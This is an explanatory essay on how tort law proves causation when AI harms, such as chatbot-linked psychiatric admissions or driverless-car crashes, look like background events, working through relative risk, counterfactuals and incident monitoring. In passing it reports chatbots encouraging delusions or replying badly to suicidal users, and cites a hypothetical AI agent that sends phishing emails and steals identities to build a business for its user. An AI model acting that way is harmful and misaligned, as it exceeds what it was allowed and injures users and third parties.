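# Legal causation for AI harms that cannot be told apart from background events

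## How a real harm can be invisible in every single case

Legal causation is the link a court requires between a defendant's conduct and a claimant's injury before it orders the defendant to pay. In most injury cases this link is barely disputed. When a car hits a pedestrian and breaks her leg, the parties argue about who was at fault. The link is harder to establish for some of the injuries that people now blame on artificial intelligence, because similar injuries happened without it. People had psychotic episodes before there were chatbots, doctors missed tumours before software read scans, and employers turned down good applicants before algorithms ranked them. If an AI system makes such events more common, the increase may show up in a count of the whole population but not in any individual's file.

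The problem is older than AI. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on tracing culpability in AI systems, notes that courts already struggle with complex causation in environmental and pharmaceutical cases. Most of the useful terms come from those cases and from epidemiology, the study of disease in populations.

### What a claimant has to prove

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can award compensation. Each US state and each EU member state has its own tort law, as *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) notes, but a negligence claim has much the same elements in most places. The claimant must normally prove four things: that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant breached that duty by failing to take reasonable care, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm counts as damage, meaning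 a loss that the law compensates. If the claimant can't prove one of these, the claim normally fails, even if the evidence for the other three is strong.

Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove that the defendant was careless. The best-known form covers defective products. The claimant must show that the product had a defect, and the manufacturer's care is no defense. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which applies tort law to AI, describes this regime as a mid-twentieth-century response to the difficulty injured people had proving a manufacturer's negligence. The regime is strictest for manufacturing defects, where one item or batch departs from its intended design. For a bad design or a missing warning, American courts often apply a test close to whether the manufacturer behaved reasonably.

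The claimant must prove causation under either route. Walker (1992), in *The Concept of Baseline Risk in Tort Litigation*, finds that both rest on the same policy that people bear the normal risks of life themselves, and a defendant does not insure them against injuries that would have happened anyway. Making AI developers strictly liable might therefore change a great deal, but it would not make it any easier to tell whether an AI caused a particular injury.

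Courts usually decide causation with the but-for test. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, a defendant's conduct caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without it. The conduct need not be the only cause. A family history of psychosis, a month of bad sleep and a chatbot that encouraged a delusion may all contribute to one person's hospital admission. If the admission would not have happened without the chatbot, its maker cannot avoid a finding of causation by pointing to the other two factors.

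Civil courts in the United States usually apply the preponderance standard, under which a fact is proved if it is more likely true than not. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of the scientific manual used by American judges, calls this a "50%-plus" standard. *Causation in Toxic Torts* (Gold, 1986) stresses that in a conventional trial the probability describes only the jury's confidence. The fact itself is either true or false. A juror who is 55% sure that the traffic light was red finds that it was red, and the driver pays for the whole injury, not 55% of it.

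### Harms that point to their cause

For some diseases, the diagnosis more or less identifies the cause. Lawyers call these signature diseases. Green and colleagues give the example of asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs that does not occur without asbestos. Mesothelioma, a cancer that mostly affects the lining of the lungs, is close to being a signature disease.

Mesothelioma is not a perfect signature of asbestos exposure. *Software for Apportionment of Asbestos-Related Mesotheliomas* puts the background rate, the rate without asbestos exposure, at about one case per million people a year. *The genetics of cancer heterogeneity and mesothelioma* reports that doctors have historically linked 80–90% of male cases of the lung-lining form to asbestos, but only 20–40% of female cases. Unrecorded exposure may explain some of that gap. The Health and Safety Executive's *Mesothelioma statistics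 for Great Britain, 2025* suggest that asbestos in ordinary buildings raised the risk for a whole generation, including people who never handled the material. Still, when a former shipyard worker develops mesothelioma, it is easy to infer that asbestos caused it.

Asbestos also causes lung cancer, but so do tobacco and other agents, and the tumour usually has no feature from which a doctor can tell which one was responsible. The British regulator can therefore only estimate how many lung cancer deaths asbestos causes, whereas it counts mesothelioma deaths individually. *Asbestos-related disease statistics, Great Britain 2026* reports 2,146 mesothelioma deaths in 2024. It assumes one asbestos-related lung cancer death for every mesothelioma death, which gives an estimate of over 2,000 a year, but that ratio is uncertain. A study of asbestos workers found a ratio of 1.3, which fell below 1.0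 after adjustment for smoking, and a later population study found 0.55.

The state benefit scheme for industrial injuries, which has to attribute disease person by person, recorded 85 new cases of asbestos-related lung cancer in 2024. Not everyone who qualifies applies, which partly explains the shortfall, but the regulator warns that counting individual cases substantially underestimates the total. Nobody seriously doubts that the missing deaths are real and are somewhere among all the other lung cancer deaths.

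Depression resembles lung cancer in this respect. So do many car crashes, although there the difficulty is in showing what caused the crash. The American Law Institute uses a passenger's broken limb as its example of easy causation, because everyone knows that a serious collision can break a bone. But it can still be unclear whether driver-assistance software caused the collision, since tired people also crash without it.

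### An invented chatbot with 260 admissions

In this invented example, a chatbot has 1,000,000 users. In a given year, 260 of them have an emergency psychiatric admission, but only 200 would have had one without the chatbot. Suppose that these figures are exactly right, with no sampling error or hidden difference between the people compared, and that every patient can prove duty, breach and damage, so only causation remains to be proved.

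Exposure here means use of the chatbot. Relative risk (RR) is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among comparable unexposed people:

RR = (260 ÷ 1,000,000) ÷ (200 ÷ 1,000,000) = 1.3

The excess cases are the observed cases minus the expected ones, 260 − 200 = 60. The excess fraction is the share of the exposed cases that those 60 make up:

Excess fraction = (RR − 1) ÷ RR = 0.3 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 23%

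Dividing 60 by 260 gives the same answer. Epidemiologists have several names for this quantity, among them "attributable risk" and "etiologic fraction".

Suppose all 260 patients sue. Nothing in their hospital files separates the 60 whose admissions the chatbot caused from the 200 who would have been admitted anyway. On the simplest reading of the evidence, each claimant's probability of causation, the chance that the admission would not have happened without the chatbot, is 23%. That is well short of 50%, so every claimant loses. The maker pays nothing for the 60 admissions the chatbot caused, and if the numbers stay the same for ten years, the total of uncompensated admissions reaches 600.

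If 500 users go to hospital instead of 260, against the same 200 expected, the relative risk is 2.5 and the excess fraction is 1.5 ÷ 2.5, or 60%. Each claimant now meets the more-likely-than-not standard, so all 500 win in full, and the maker pays for 200 admissions that would have happened anyway.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions expected without the chatbot | 200 | 200 |
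| Admissions observed | 260 | 500 |
| Excess cases | 60 | 300 |
| Relative risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Excess fraction | 23% | 60% |
| Claimants who win | 0 | 500 |
| Wrong results | 60 injured people get nothing | 200 people get paid for admissions the chatbot did not cause |

Each judge decided sensibly, because a judge who can only say yes or no would make the fewest mistakes by ruling this way. Paying all 260 claimants in the first version would produce 200 mistakes instead of 60, and turning away all 500 in the second would produce 300 instead of 200. But within each version, the mistakes all favor the same side. In ordinary litigation, some careless drivers escape liability and some careful ones are held liable, so over many cases the errors partly offset each other. Here, every mistake goes against the injured in the first version and against the maker in the second.

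Some writers criticize the simple reading, partly because an excess is a net figure. A chatbot that set off 100 admissions and prevented 40 would also show an excess of 60. Others accept the probabilities but would award each claimant a share of the damages equal to the probability of causation, instead of all or nothing.

The first version closely resembles a real case. Vietnam veterans sued the makers of Agent Orange, a herbicide contaminated with dioxin, over cancers and other illnesses. In 1984 a federal court tentatively approved a settlement, and Walker quotes part of its reasoning. The court considered what would follow if the herbicide had added no more cases of a certain cancer than the veterans would have had without it, and if no one had meaningful proof about his or her own case. Virtually no veteran could then show that the cancer was more likely due to Agent Orange than part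 of the "background" level. The court could reach this conclusion without believing the herbicide was harmless, because at most half of the cases would be due to it.

### Can it cause this, and did it cause this one?

Courts distinguish general causation, which is whether an exposure can cause this kind of harm in people at all, from specific causation, which is whether it caused this claimant's harm. General causation is built into the numbers in both versions of the invented example, but the 260 claimants still lose on specific causation.

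Epidemiologists work on the general question. Green and colleagues describe studies from the 1950s in which Richard Doll and Bradford Hill found that people who smoked 10 to 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of non-smokers. This helped to establish that smoking causes the disease. A relative risk of ten means an excess fraction of 90%, so it seems easy to infer that smoking caused a particular smoker's cancer. The same inference is much harder with a relative risk of 1.3, which means an excess fraction of about 23%.

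A larger study can estimate the 60 more precisely, but it still cannot identify which patients they are. The American Law Institute says that when other agents can produce the same disease, group studies cannot distinguish a person harmed by one agent from a person harmed by another. This problem mostly disappears with a signature disease, because proof that the patient has the disease is proof of its cause. The Institute also treats general and specific causation as aids to organising the analysis, not as separate requirements that every claimant must meet. Someone with strong direct evidence of what happened may never need a population study.

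### Which AI harms fit the pattern

Psychiatric crises fit this pattern well. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* sets the first figure beside the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive had recently reported. Together, these figures give 560,000 people a week. That number is alarming, but we can infer almost nothing about causation from it. OpenAI notes that such distress occurs in every human society, and the estimate does not measure how many of the 560,000 would have been unwell without ChatGPT. It corresponds to the 260 in the invented example, but we have no figure corresponding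 to the 200.

Depression is no easier to attribute to a chatbot. In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) sketch a study of heavy chatbot use among teenagers and note that earlier mental health, family income, social media and friendships could also explain a difference in depression. Causation may also run the other way, since a teenager prone to depression may seek out a chatbot to talk to.

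Missed diagnoses and job rejections caused by AI can also look the same as those that would have happened anyway. Parikh and colleagues distinguish personal exposure, where someone chooses to use an AI tool, from ambient exposure, where an institution uses one to make decisions about people. A rejected applicant may not know that software ranked the applications, and would have to find that out before asking what effect it had.

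Other AI harms leave a clear individual trace, so relative risks are mostly unnecessary for proving causation. If a chatbot invents a criminal conviction for a named person and an employer withdraws a job offer because of it, the false text and the employer's email show what happened. The same is true of a faked sexual image made from someone's photograph, or a dosing program that orders ten times the correct amount of a drug an hour before the patient collapses. Green and colleagues note that scientific evidence of causation may be unnecessary when the mechanism is well understood or the effect follows closely on the cause. These claimants can still face disputes over who was at fault, even when everyone agrees that the system did the damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that harms can be hard to trace to a particular design choice, and that developers, application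 builders, deployers and users share responsibility.

Harms of the same type can differ in whether they leave a trace. If software steers a vehicle into a parked lorry, the vehicle's log can record it. But if months of reliable automation made a driver slightly less attentive, the resulting crash probably leaves no trace of that cause and will look like any other case of a driver who reacted too late. Chatbot cases often come with a complete transcript, which proves exposure and may reveal a good deal about timing and content. A psychiatrist who reads it still has to judge whether the patient would have been hospitalised anyway.

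## Choosing what to compare the AI system with

A psychiatrist who says that a patient would have gone to hospital anyway is comparing what happened with another course of events, which lawyers and epidemiologists call the counterfactual. In the invented example, the counterfactual was a year without the chatbot, in which 200 users would have had an emergency admission. But the maker could also have kept the previous version online, or released the current one with an extra safeguard. Each alternative would have led to a different number of admissions, so each gives a different excess.

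### Four comparisons for the same 260 admissions

Suppose the previous version would have led to 250 admissions among the same million users. The current version would have led to 220 if it had a safeguard that stopped it from playing along with delusions and directed users to a crisis line. Suppose too that all the users are customers of a health insurer that replaced its nurse phone line with the chatbot. If the insurer had kept the nurses, 120 customers would have needed admission.

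| Compared with | Admissions expected | Excess cases | Relative risk | Excess fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot, and nothing in its place | 200 | 60 | 1.30 | 23% |
| The previous version | 250 | 10 | 1.04 | 4% |
| The same version with a safeguard | 220 | 40 | 1.18 | 15% |
| The nurses' phone line | 120 | 140 | 2.17 | 54% |

Depending on the comparison, the chatbot barely changes the number of admissions or more than doubles it. If the customers sue the insurer for closing the phone line, each has a 54% probability of causation on the simple reading, so all 260 win, but they would all lose using any other row of the table. Even "without the chatbot" is ambiguous, because the figure of 200 assumes that the users would have had no other help.

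The right comparison depends mostly on what the claimant says the defendant did wrong. Someone who blames a rushed update has to compare it with the previous version. A regulator deciding whether to allow such chatbots at all would care more about the figure of 60. But that figure rarely fits a negligence claim. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, the law professor Gabriel Weil points out that under current American law, simply not building or deploying an AI system does not count as a reasonable precaution. The claimant has to name something else the developer should have done.

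Claims about defective design often work in a similar way. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) describes the American approach, in which a product can be defective if a reasonable alternative design would have avoided or limited a foreseeable harm. In one of the suits against OpenAI, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), the plaintiffs allege that safer alternatives to GPT-4o were feasible, such as a true refusal to continue conversations about self-harm and a robust way of escalating a crisis. They also allege that adequate warnings would have prevented the user's death. These allegations call for separate comparisons, one with a chatbot that has better guardrails and one with the same chatbot plus a warning, and the two could give different answers about causation.

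The claimant then has to show what the alternative would have done. This is hard outside invented examples because nobody has run the safer version on the same users. Fernández Llorca and colleagues warn that proving a better design can be an enormous and sometimes unfeasible task when a system is opaque and continues to learn after release.

### The careless part has to make the difference

A driver doing 40 in a 30 zone hits a child who runs out just in front of the car. If the driver would have hit the child just as hard at 30, the driving caused the injury but the speeding did not, so a negligence claim based on the speeding fails. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) explains that the claimant must show that the injury came from the aspect of the defendant's conduct that made it unreasonably risky. Scholars sometimes call this requirement tortious-aspect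 causation.

In the chatbot example, suppose the maker's only carelessness was leaving out the safeguard. The chatbot caused 60 admissions, but 20 of them would have happened even with the safeguard. Those 20 patients would lose a negligence claim even if they could prove beyond doubt that the chatbot put them in hospital.

Weil expects problems of this kind to defeat many claims against AI developers. *The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) describes a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails and steals people's identities, which the user could neither prevent nor detect. To win, the victims would have to prove that the developer left out a specific precaution that would have stopped this, and they may not be able to identify one. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) adds that negligence law would only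 require developers to follow well-established safety practices, even though nobody knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe.

Ramakrishnan restates Weil's argument using the example of a developer that carelessly skips a safety test before releasing a model, which then gives someone dangerous advice. The injured person must prove both that the developer should have run the test and that, if it had, it would have held the model back or fixed it. The second point may be hard to prove because the model is so opaque. Weil's solution is strict liability.

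Ramakrishnan replies that courts have often relaxed the rules to deal with such gaps in proof. When a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, for instance, the injured person can rarely prove that they would have obeyed a warning. Some courts therefore use a "heeding presumption", which lets the case go to a jury on fairly weak evidence that the warning would have worked.

He also relies on *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which a woman developed a rare and fatal lung disease after doctors prescribed twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug. The plaintiff had to link the disease to the overdose, not just to the drug. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it.

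Ramakrishnan finds that courts are especially lenient about proof of causation when the defendant's carelessness is clear. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a sailor went overboard, and the crew had last seen him more than five hours before they noticed he was missing. The captain chose not to attempt a rescue. Nobody could show that a search would have saved the sailor, but the court ordered full damages.

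### A skipped test, with numbers

Suppose the chatbot's maker skipped a test that any careful developer would have run. There is an 80% chance that the test would have revealed the problem with delusions, and a 75% chance that the maker would then have added the safeguard. The safeguard would have prevented 40 of the 260 admissions. For a claimant about whom we know nothing else, the probability that the skipped test made the difference is:

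0.80 × 0.75 × (40 ÷ 260) ≈ 9%

This example clearly shows Weil's problem. There was a 23% probability that the chatbot caused the admission, but the relevant probability fell to 9% because the claimant had to prove negligence.

A court that followed Ramakrishnan could presume that the test would have revealed the problem and that the maker would have acted on it. This seems fair, since we are unsure about these two steps only because the maker skipped the test, and without the presumption developers would have a reason not to test. But the presumption raises the probability to only 15%, because 220 of the 260 patients would have gone to hospital even with the safeguard.

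The court could go further and apply Calabresi's reasoning to the admission itself. Leaving out the safeguard was careless because it made psychiatric crises more likely, and each claimant had a psychiatric crisis. All 260 claimants could then take their cases to a jury. If they all won, the maker would pay for 220 admissions that the missing safeguard did not cause. The reasoning was safer in *Zuchowicz*, where the disease was so rare that few people would have developed it by chance, whereas psychiatric admissions are much more common.

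Ramakrishnan's reply works better when there is strong evidence about the individual. For example, a transcript might show the chatbot telling a user with bipolar disorder to stop taking lithium, and the user might stop the next day and be in hospital within weeks. If the maker skipped a standard test for this sort of advice, the main remaining doubt is whether the test would have changed anything, and a court could reasonably resolve that in the patient's favor. Weil still has a point if no standard test existed, because the patient would then struggle to show any carelessness, and courts are lenient about causation mostly when the carelessness is clear.

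Strict liability would remove the question of the skipped test, so the 20 patients whom the safeguard would not have helped would have a valid claim in principle, but every claimant would be back at 23% and would still lose. Ramakrishnan suspects that judges would continue to take the developer's carelessness into account without saying so. He adds, more speculatively, that they might dismiss more cases on causation, including some against careless developers.

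### When a system helps on balance but hurts new people

The comparison can also make a real harm disappear. Suppose a city replaces its human taxi drivers with driverless cars, and the number of people injured in taxi crashes falls from 200 a year to 150. The change prevented 70 injuries and caused 20 new ones:

200 − 70 + 20 = 150

The relative risk is 150 ÷ 200, or 0.75, and the excess is −50. The formula for the excess fraction gives −33%, which cannot be a probability. Twenty people have injuries they would not have had with human drivers, and they meet the but-for test as well as any other claimant, but someone who saw only the totals might conclude that the cars had hurt nobody.

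The totals do not even show that there were 20 new injuries, because any number from 0 to 150 fits the data. The same fall would occur if the cars prevented 50 injuries and caused none, or if they prevented all 200 and caused 150 new ones.

A different comparison can reveal the harm. If a single software fault caused all 20 new injuries, the same cars without the fault would have injured 130 people. The 150 actual injuries are 20 more than that, a relative risk of about 1.15. An injured person claiming that the fault made the car defective would want this comparison, while the company would prefer a comparison with human drivers.

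The company's overall record can still matter in court, but mainly for deciding negligence rather than causation. Ramakrishnan notes that judges deciding whether a carmaker was negligent look at the product line's overall fatality rates, among other things. So a claimant could prove that a driverless car caused the injury and still lose because the company had been reasonably careful.

### Driverless cars and human drivers

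In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, published *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The paper compares the crash rates of Waymo's driverless taxis with those of human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024.

Their main difficulty was that the two groups report crashes differently. During those years, federal rules required operators of driverless cars to report almost any contact, while human drivers report only about half of their crashes to the police. The researchers started with 1,692 federal records from all operators, which described 977 separate incidents. They removed the ones that were not crashes, did not happen on a public road or did not involve the automation, along with two that had no usable description. They then read the remaining 736 accounts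 and judged that a reasonable person would have reported about 22% of the crashes to the police.

The study compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers, using police reports and official mileage estimates from the same urban areas for the human figures. It left out freeways because the driverless cars did not use them at the time. Collision Repair Mag reports 64 crashes in almost 50 million driverless miles and 900,509 crashes in about 222 billion human miles. Smart Cities Dive reports the rates as 1.28 and 4.06 crashes per million miles, so Waymo's was 68% lower. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 200 crashes instead of 64.

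The result varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the reduction at 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher, but that means very little because its cars drove only about 555,000 miles there. At the average human rate for the four cities, about two crashes would be expected over that distance.

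A comparison with all human drivers includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and people in old cars. The evidence so far suggests that Waymo's advantage is almost as large when it is compared only with people in new cars with modern safety features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Compared with all drivers, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, it had 86% and 90% fewer.

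Location matters more. Waymo reports that, over 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. The reduction was 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix, even though Waymo's cars had slightly more injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco (0.67, against 0.56 in Phoenix). San Francisco's reduction was larger because its human benchmark is more than three times as high. Waymo adjusts these benchmarks for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

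Some of the reduction in injuries may come from empty cars rather than good driving. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates that about 52% of the driverless cars that crashed had no passenger. In the crashes that Jang compared, someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless ones and 66% of the human ones, but the driverless figure rose to 44% when the car had a passenger. Empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. A human taxi always has at least a driver who can get hurt, so an empty car does reduce injuries, but this doesn't show that the software avoids dangerous collisions. Whether it should count as a benefit of the technology depends again on the question being asked.

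Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark in every category the company lists, but these totals could still include new injuries, as in the invented city. The reduction was 96% for collisions between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% for front-to-rear crashes, where there were 88 against an expected 169. Some of those 88 might involve a car that stopped where a human driver would have kept going, but the category total doesn't show whether any did.

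Jang's work suggests that driverless cars have a different mix of crashes from human drivers, not just fewer. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the driverless car was stationary at impact 65% of the time, compared with 6% for human-driven cars. Many of these driverless cars may have stopped sensibly before someone else hit them. Jang compared only the mix of crash types, which does not show whether any type became more common per mile.

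For some injuries, none of this is necessary. Teoh and colleagues mention a pedestrian whom another vehicle threw into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car dragged the pedestrian, probably making the injuries worse. The useful comparison is with a car that stopped and stayed where it was, so crash rates are irrelevant.

### People who never chose to use the AI

In Parikh and colleagues' terms, a passenger in a driverless taxi has personal exposure to the AI system, while the Cruise pedestrian, who had not ordered a driverless taxi, had ambient exposure. One person can have both kinds. A patient may ask a chatbot about chest pain and then wait in an emergency department where software sets the order in which patients are seen. Someone else in the same queue may never have used a chatbot and so have only ambient exposure.

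This makes it risky to treat people who don't use AI as the unexposed group. If the hospital uses the software for everyone, all its patients are exposed, so the comparison has to come from another hospital or an earlier period. Personal use can also affect people who aren't users themselves. Parikh and colleagues note that when algorithms learn from collective behaviour, one person's use can change what friends see in their feeds.

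Suppose something like this happens with the invented chatbot, and content from its users raises admissions among a million comparable non-users from 200 to 230. A researcher who compares the two groups would find an excess of 30 and a relative risk of 1.13. But the real excess among users is still 60, and the content has caused another 30 admissions among people who never opened the app. The comparison misses half of the harm to users and all of the harm to non-users.

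### When the product changes during the year

A chatbot may change between January and December while keeping the same name, whereas a drug with the same name and dose normally stays the same. Parikh and colleagues call AI a non-stationary exposure because updates change the system between observations. Even within one version, the chatbot adapts to each user, so two people who use it for an hour a day may have very different conversations.

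Suppose instead that the 260 admissions came from a year in which the maker replaced the model on 1 July. Without the chatbot, there would have been 100 admissions in each half of the year, but there were 110 in the first half and 150 in the second. The relative risk for the year is still 1.3, but it was 1.1 with the old model and 1.5 with the new one, so the excess fraction rose from 9% to 33%. The annual figure of 23% is too high for patients who fell ill before the replacement and too low for those who fell ill after it.

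The law firm Hogan Lovells warns that updates and retraining can make it harder to identify which system caused an injury. A claimant who used a chatbot from March to September needs to know which model produced which conversations. The app's name will stay the same, so that information may exist only in the maker's version records.

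## Spotting a possible excess in incident reports

The invented example gave both the number of admissions, 260, and the number that would have happened anyway, 200. In practice, nobody starts with either number. Cases come to light one at a time, when a mother writes to a regulator about her son, a doctor describes a patient at a conference, or a journalist covers a lawsuit. If one in ten of the 260 admissions led to such a report, a regulator would have 26 reports but would not know whether that was a lot.

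Drug regulators have dealt with this problem since the 1960s. Trials before approval usually involve a few thousand people, so they can easily miss a side effect that affects one patient in 50,000. Regulators therefore collect reports from doctors, patients and manufacturers who suspect that a medicine did harm, and search them for signals, which are possible links between a product and a harm that are worth investigating.

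### From scattered reports to a signal

The usual way to search a large collection of reports is disproportionality analysis, which checks whether one kind of harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a product. Suppose a regulator has 2,600 reports about chatbots, and 600 of them are about product A.

| | Self-harm reports | Other reports | All reports | Self-harm share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
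| Product A | 30 | 570 | 600 | 5% |
| Other products | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 | 2% |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the first share divided by the second:

PRR = (30 ÷ 600) ÷ (40 ÷ 2,000) = 5% ÷ 2% = 2.5

If self-harm made up the same share of product A's reports as of other products' reports, product A would have about 12 self-harm reports instead of 30. Under one common rule, a drug regulator looks further if there are at least three reports, the PRR is at least 2, and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4. A chi-squared value that high makes chance an unlikely explanation. Here it is about 15, so someone should read the 30 reports.

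The table doesn't count users or non-users, so the 2.5 cannot be read as a relative risk. If it were one, the excess fraction would be 60%, enough for every claimant to win on the simple reading. Suppose 10 million people use product A and another 10 million use the other products. Product A would then have 3 self-harm reports per million users, and the others would have 4. Product A's PRR would be high only because its users file far fewer reports about everything else.

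The PRR can also change a great deal when nobody's risk has changed:

| What happens to product A's reports | Self-harm reports | All reports | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 600 | 2.5 |
| The maker fixes a billing fault, and 300 complaints disappear | 30 | 300 | 5.0 |
| A news story prompts 30 more families to report old cases | 60 | 630 | 4.8 |
| Ten self-harm reports turn out to be duplicates | 20 | 590 | 1.7 |

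The arithmetic would work just as well for AI, but it needs a large shared database that includes routine complaints as well as serious ones. The public AI incident databases mostly collect news stories, and journalists rarely report routine problems such as a chatbot's billing faults.

### Judging one report at a time

Once there is a signal, someone has to read the individual reports and judge whether the product caused each reported harm. A common tool for this is the Naranjo scale, which researchers in Toronto published in 1981. It has ten questions about a suspected drug reaction, and an unknown answer scores zero.

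| Question | Yes | No | Can it be asked of a chatbot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | Yes |
| Did the harm begin after the exposure? | +2 | −1 | Yes, from account records |
| Did the person improve after stopping? | +1 | 0 | Yes, if they survived |
| Did the harm return on restarting? | +2 | −1 | Only if they went back on their own |
| Could other causes alone explain it? | −1 | +2 | Yes, but the answer is rarely a clear no |
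| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | Hardly ever |
| Was there a toxic level in the blood? | +1 | 0 | No |
| Did it get worse with a higher dose? | +1 | 0 | Roughly, using hours of use |
| Did the person react this way to a similar product before? | +1 | 0 | Yes |
| Did objective evidence confirm the harm? | +1 | 0 | Yes |

A total of 9 or more makes the link "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and anything lower "doubtful".

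One of the 260 patients started using the chatbot in March and went to hospital in June (+2). Her delusions got worse as her use rose from one hour a day to six (+1), and they faded in hospital, where she had no phone (+1). A psychiatrist confirmed the diagnosis (+1), but she has a family history of psychosis and had been sleeping badly (−1). Her total is 4, so the link is "possible". If she goes back to the chatbot in September and relapses, her total rises to 6 and the link becomes "probable".

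Each of these answers is weaker for a chatbot than for a drug. The hospital that took away her phone also gave her medication and regular sleep. She may have spent six hours a day on the app because she was already becoming ill, and the same could be true of her return in September. Deliberately restarting the exposure as a test would be unethical with a harm this serious. "Probable" here is a label for a range of scores and doesn't mean that the probability of causation is above 50%.

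The question about timing is even less useful when people use a chatbot every day. Almost all of the 260 patients would get two points for it, including most of the 200 who would have gone to hospital anyway.

American courts give case reports little weight as proof of causation. In *Glastetter v. Novartis* (2001), a woman had a stroke after taking a drug to stop producing breast milk. The federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of her experts, who had relied partly on case reports, noting that such reports do little to rule out other causes and often leave out important facts. The court considered reports in which a patient stopped and restarted the drug to be stronger evidence, because they allow a comparison of the same patient on and off the drug, but there were too few of them.

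Reports can still matter for other legal questions. In *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011), investors sued the maker of a cold remedy because it had not told them about users who lost their sense of smell. The Supreme Court held that such reports can be important to investors even when there are too few to be statistically significant. In an injury case, complaints may help show that a chatbot's maker knew about a danger and should have warned people.

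### Separating more harm from more use

AI incident reports add another difficulty, because the number of users has grown so quickly that reports would probably multiply even if the systems were getting safer. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) try to separate growth in use from changes in safety in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*.

An analyst starts with a precise monitoring question that specifies the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to be counted, and the timeframe. For the invented chatbot, the question might be how many emergency psychiatric admissions (the risk event) occur per year (the timeframe) among adults (the subject) who use it at least once a week (the opportunity). The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods and checks which grew faster. If exposure and harm per exposure are both rising,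 the trend is "escalating". If exposure is rising while harm per exposure falls, it is "mitigating". Two other labels, "concentrating" and "receding", cover cases where exposure is shrinking.

The estimates can come from direct measurement, a combination of partial sources, or experts. If the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should decline to give an estimate. This rule is sensible because people could otherwise conclude from missing data that there was no harm.

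Mengesha and colleagues' main case study concerns conversations in which US users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is one in which the AI system encourages such thoughts or behavior or fails to discourage them. They first looked in two public databases, the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD. Both rely on news reports, which favor sudden, dramatic events covered in English over slow, diffuse harms.

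The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024, each about one suicide, and 12 for 2025. But the estimated number of harmful conversations behind those entries rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of that increase came from two entries that described whole populations, one of which covered an OpenAI statement about its users. The OECD monitor had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but only one case for 2024 and three for 2025 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories.

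These counts were far too small to estimate the total, so the researchers combined other sources. They estimated that the number of Americans using chatbots each week rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week, which is OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT. They used OpenAI's test results to estimate that the chatbot replied badly about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

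| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with a bad reply (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share with a bad reply | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

The result was "mitigating" because there were more bad replies in total but fewer per conversation. Someone who looked only at the total would have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous.

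The researchers judged that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. Bad replies could therefore have numbered from 1.2 to 4.8 million in 2024 and from 2 to 8 million in 2025, so the number may not have risen. A simulation using these ranges gave "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%.

The totals of 2.4 and 4 million are probably too high, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The trend would still hold if the tests exaggerate the problem equally for old and new models, but nobody outside the company can easily check that. The threefold rise in exposure reflects only the researchers' estimate of the growth in users, because they applied the same 0.15% to every month.

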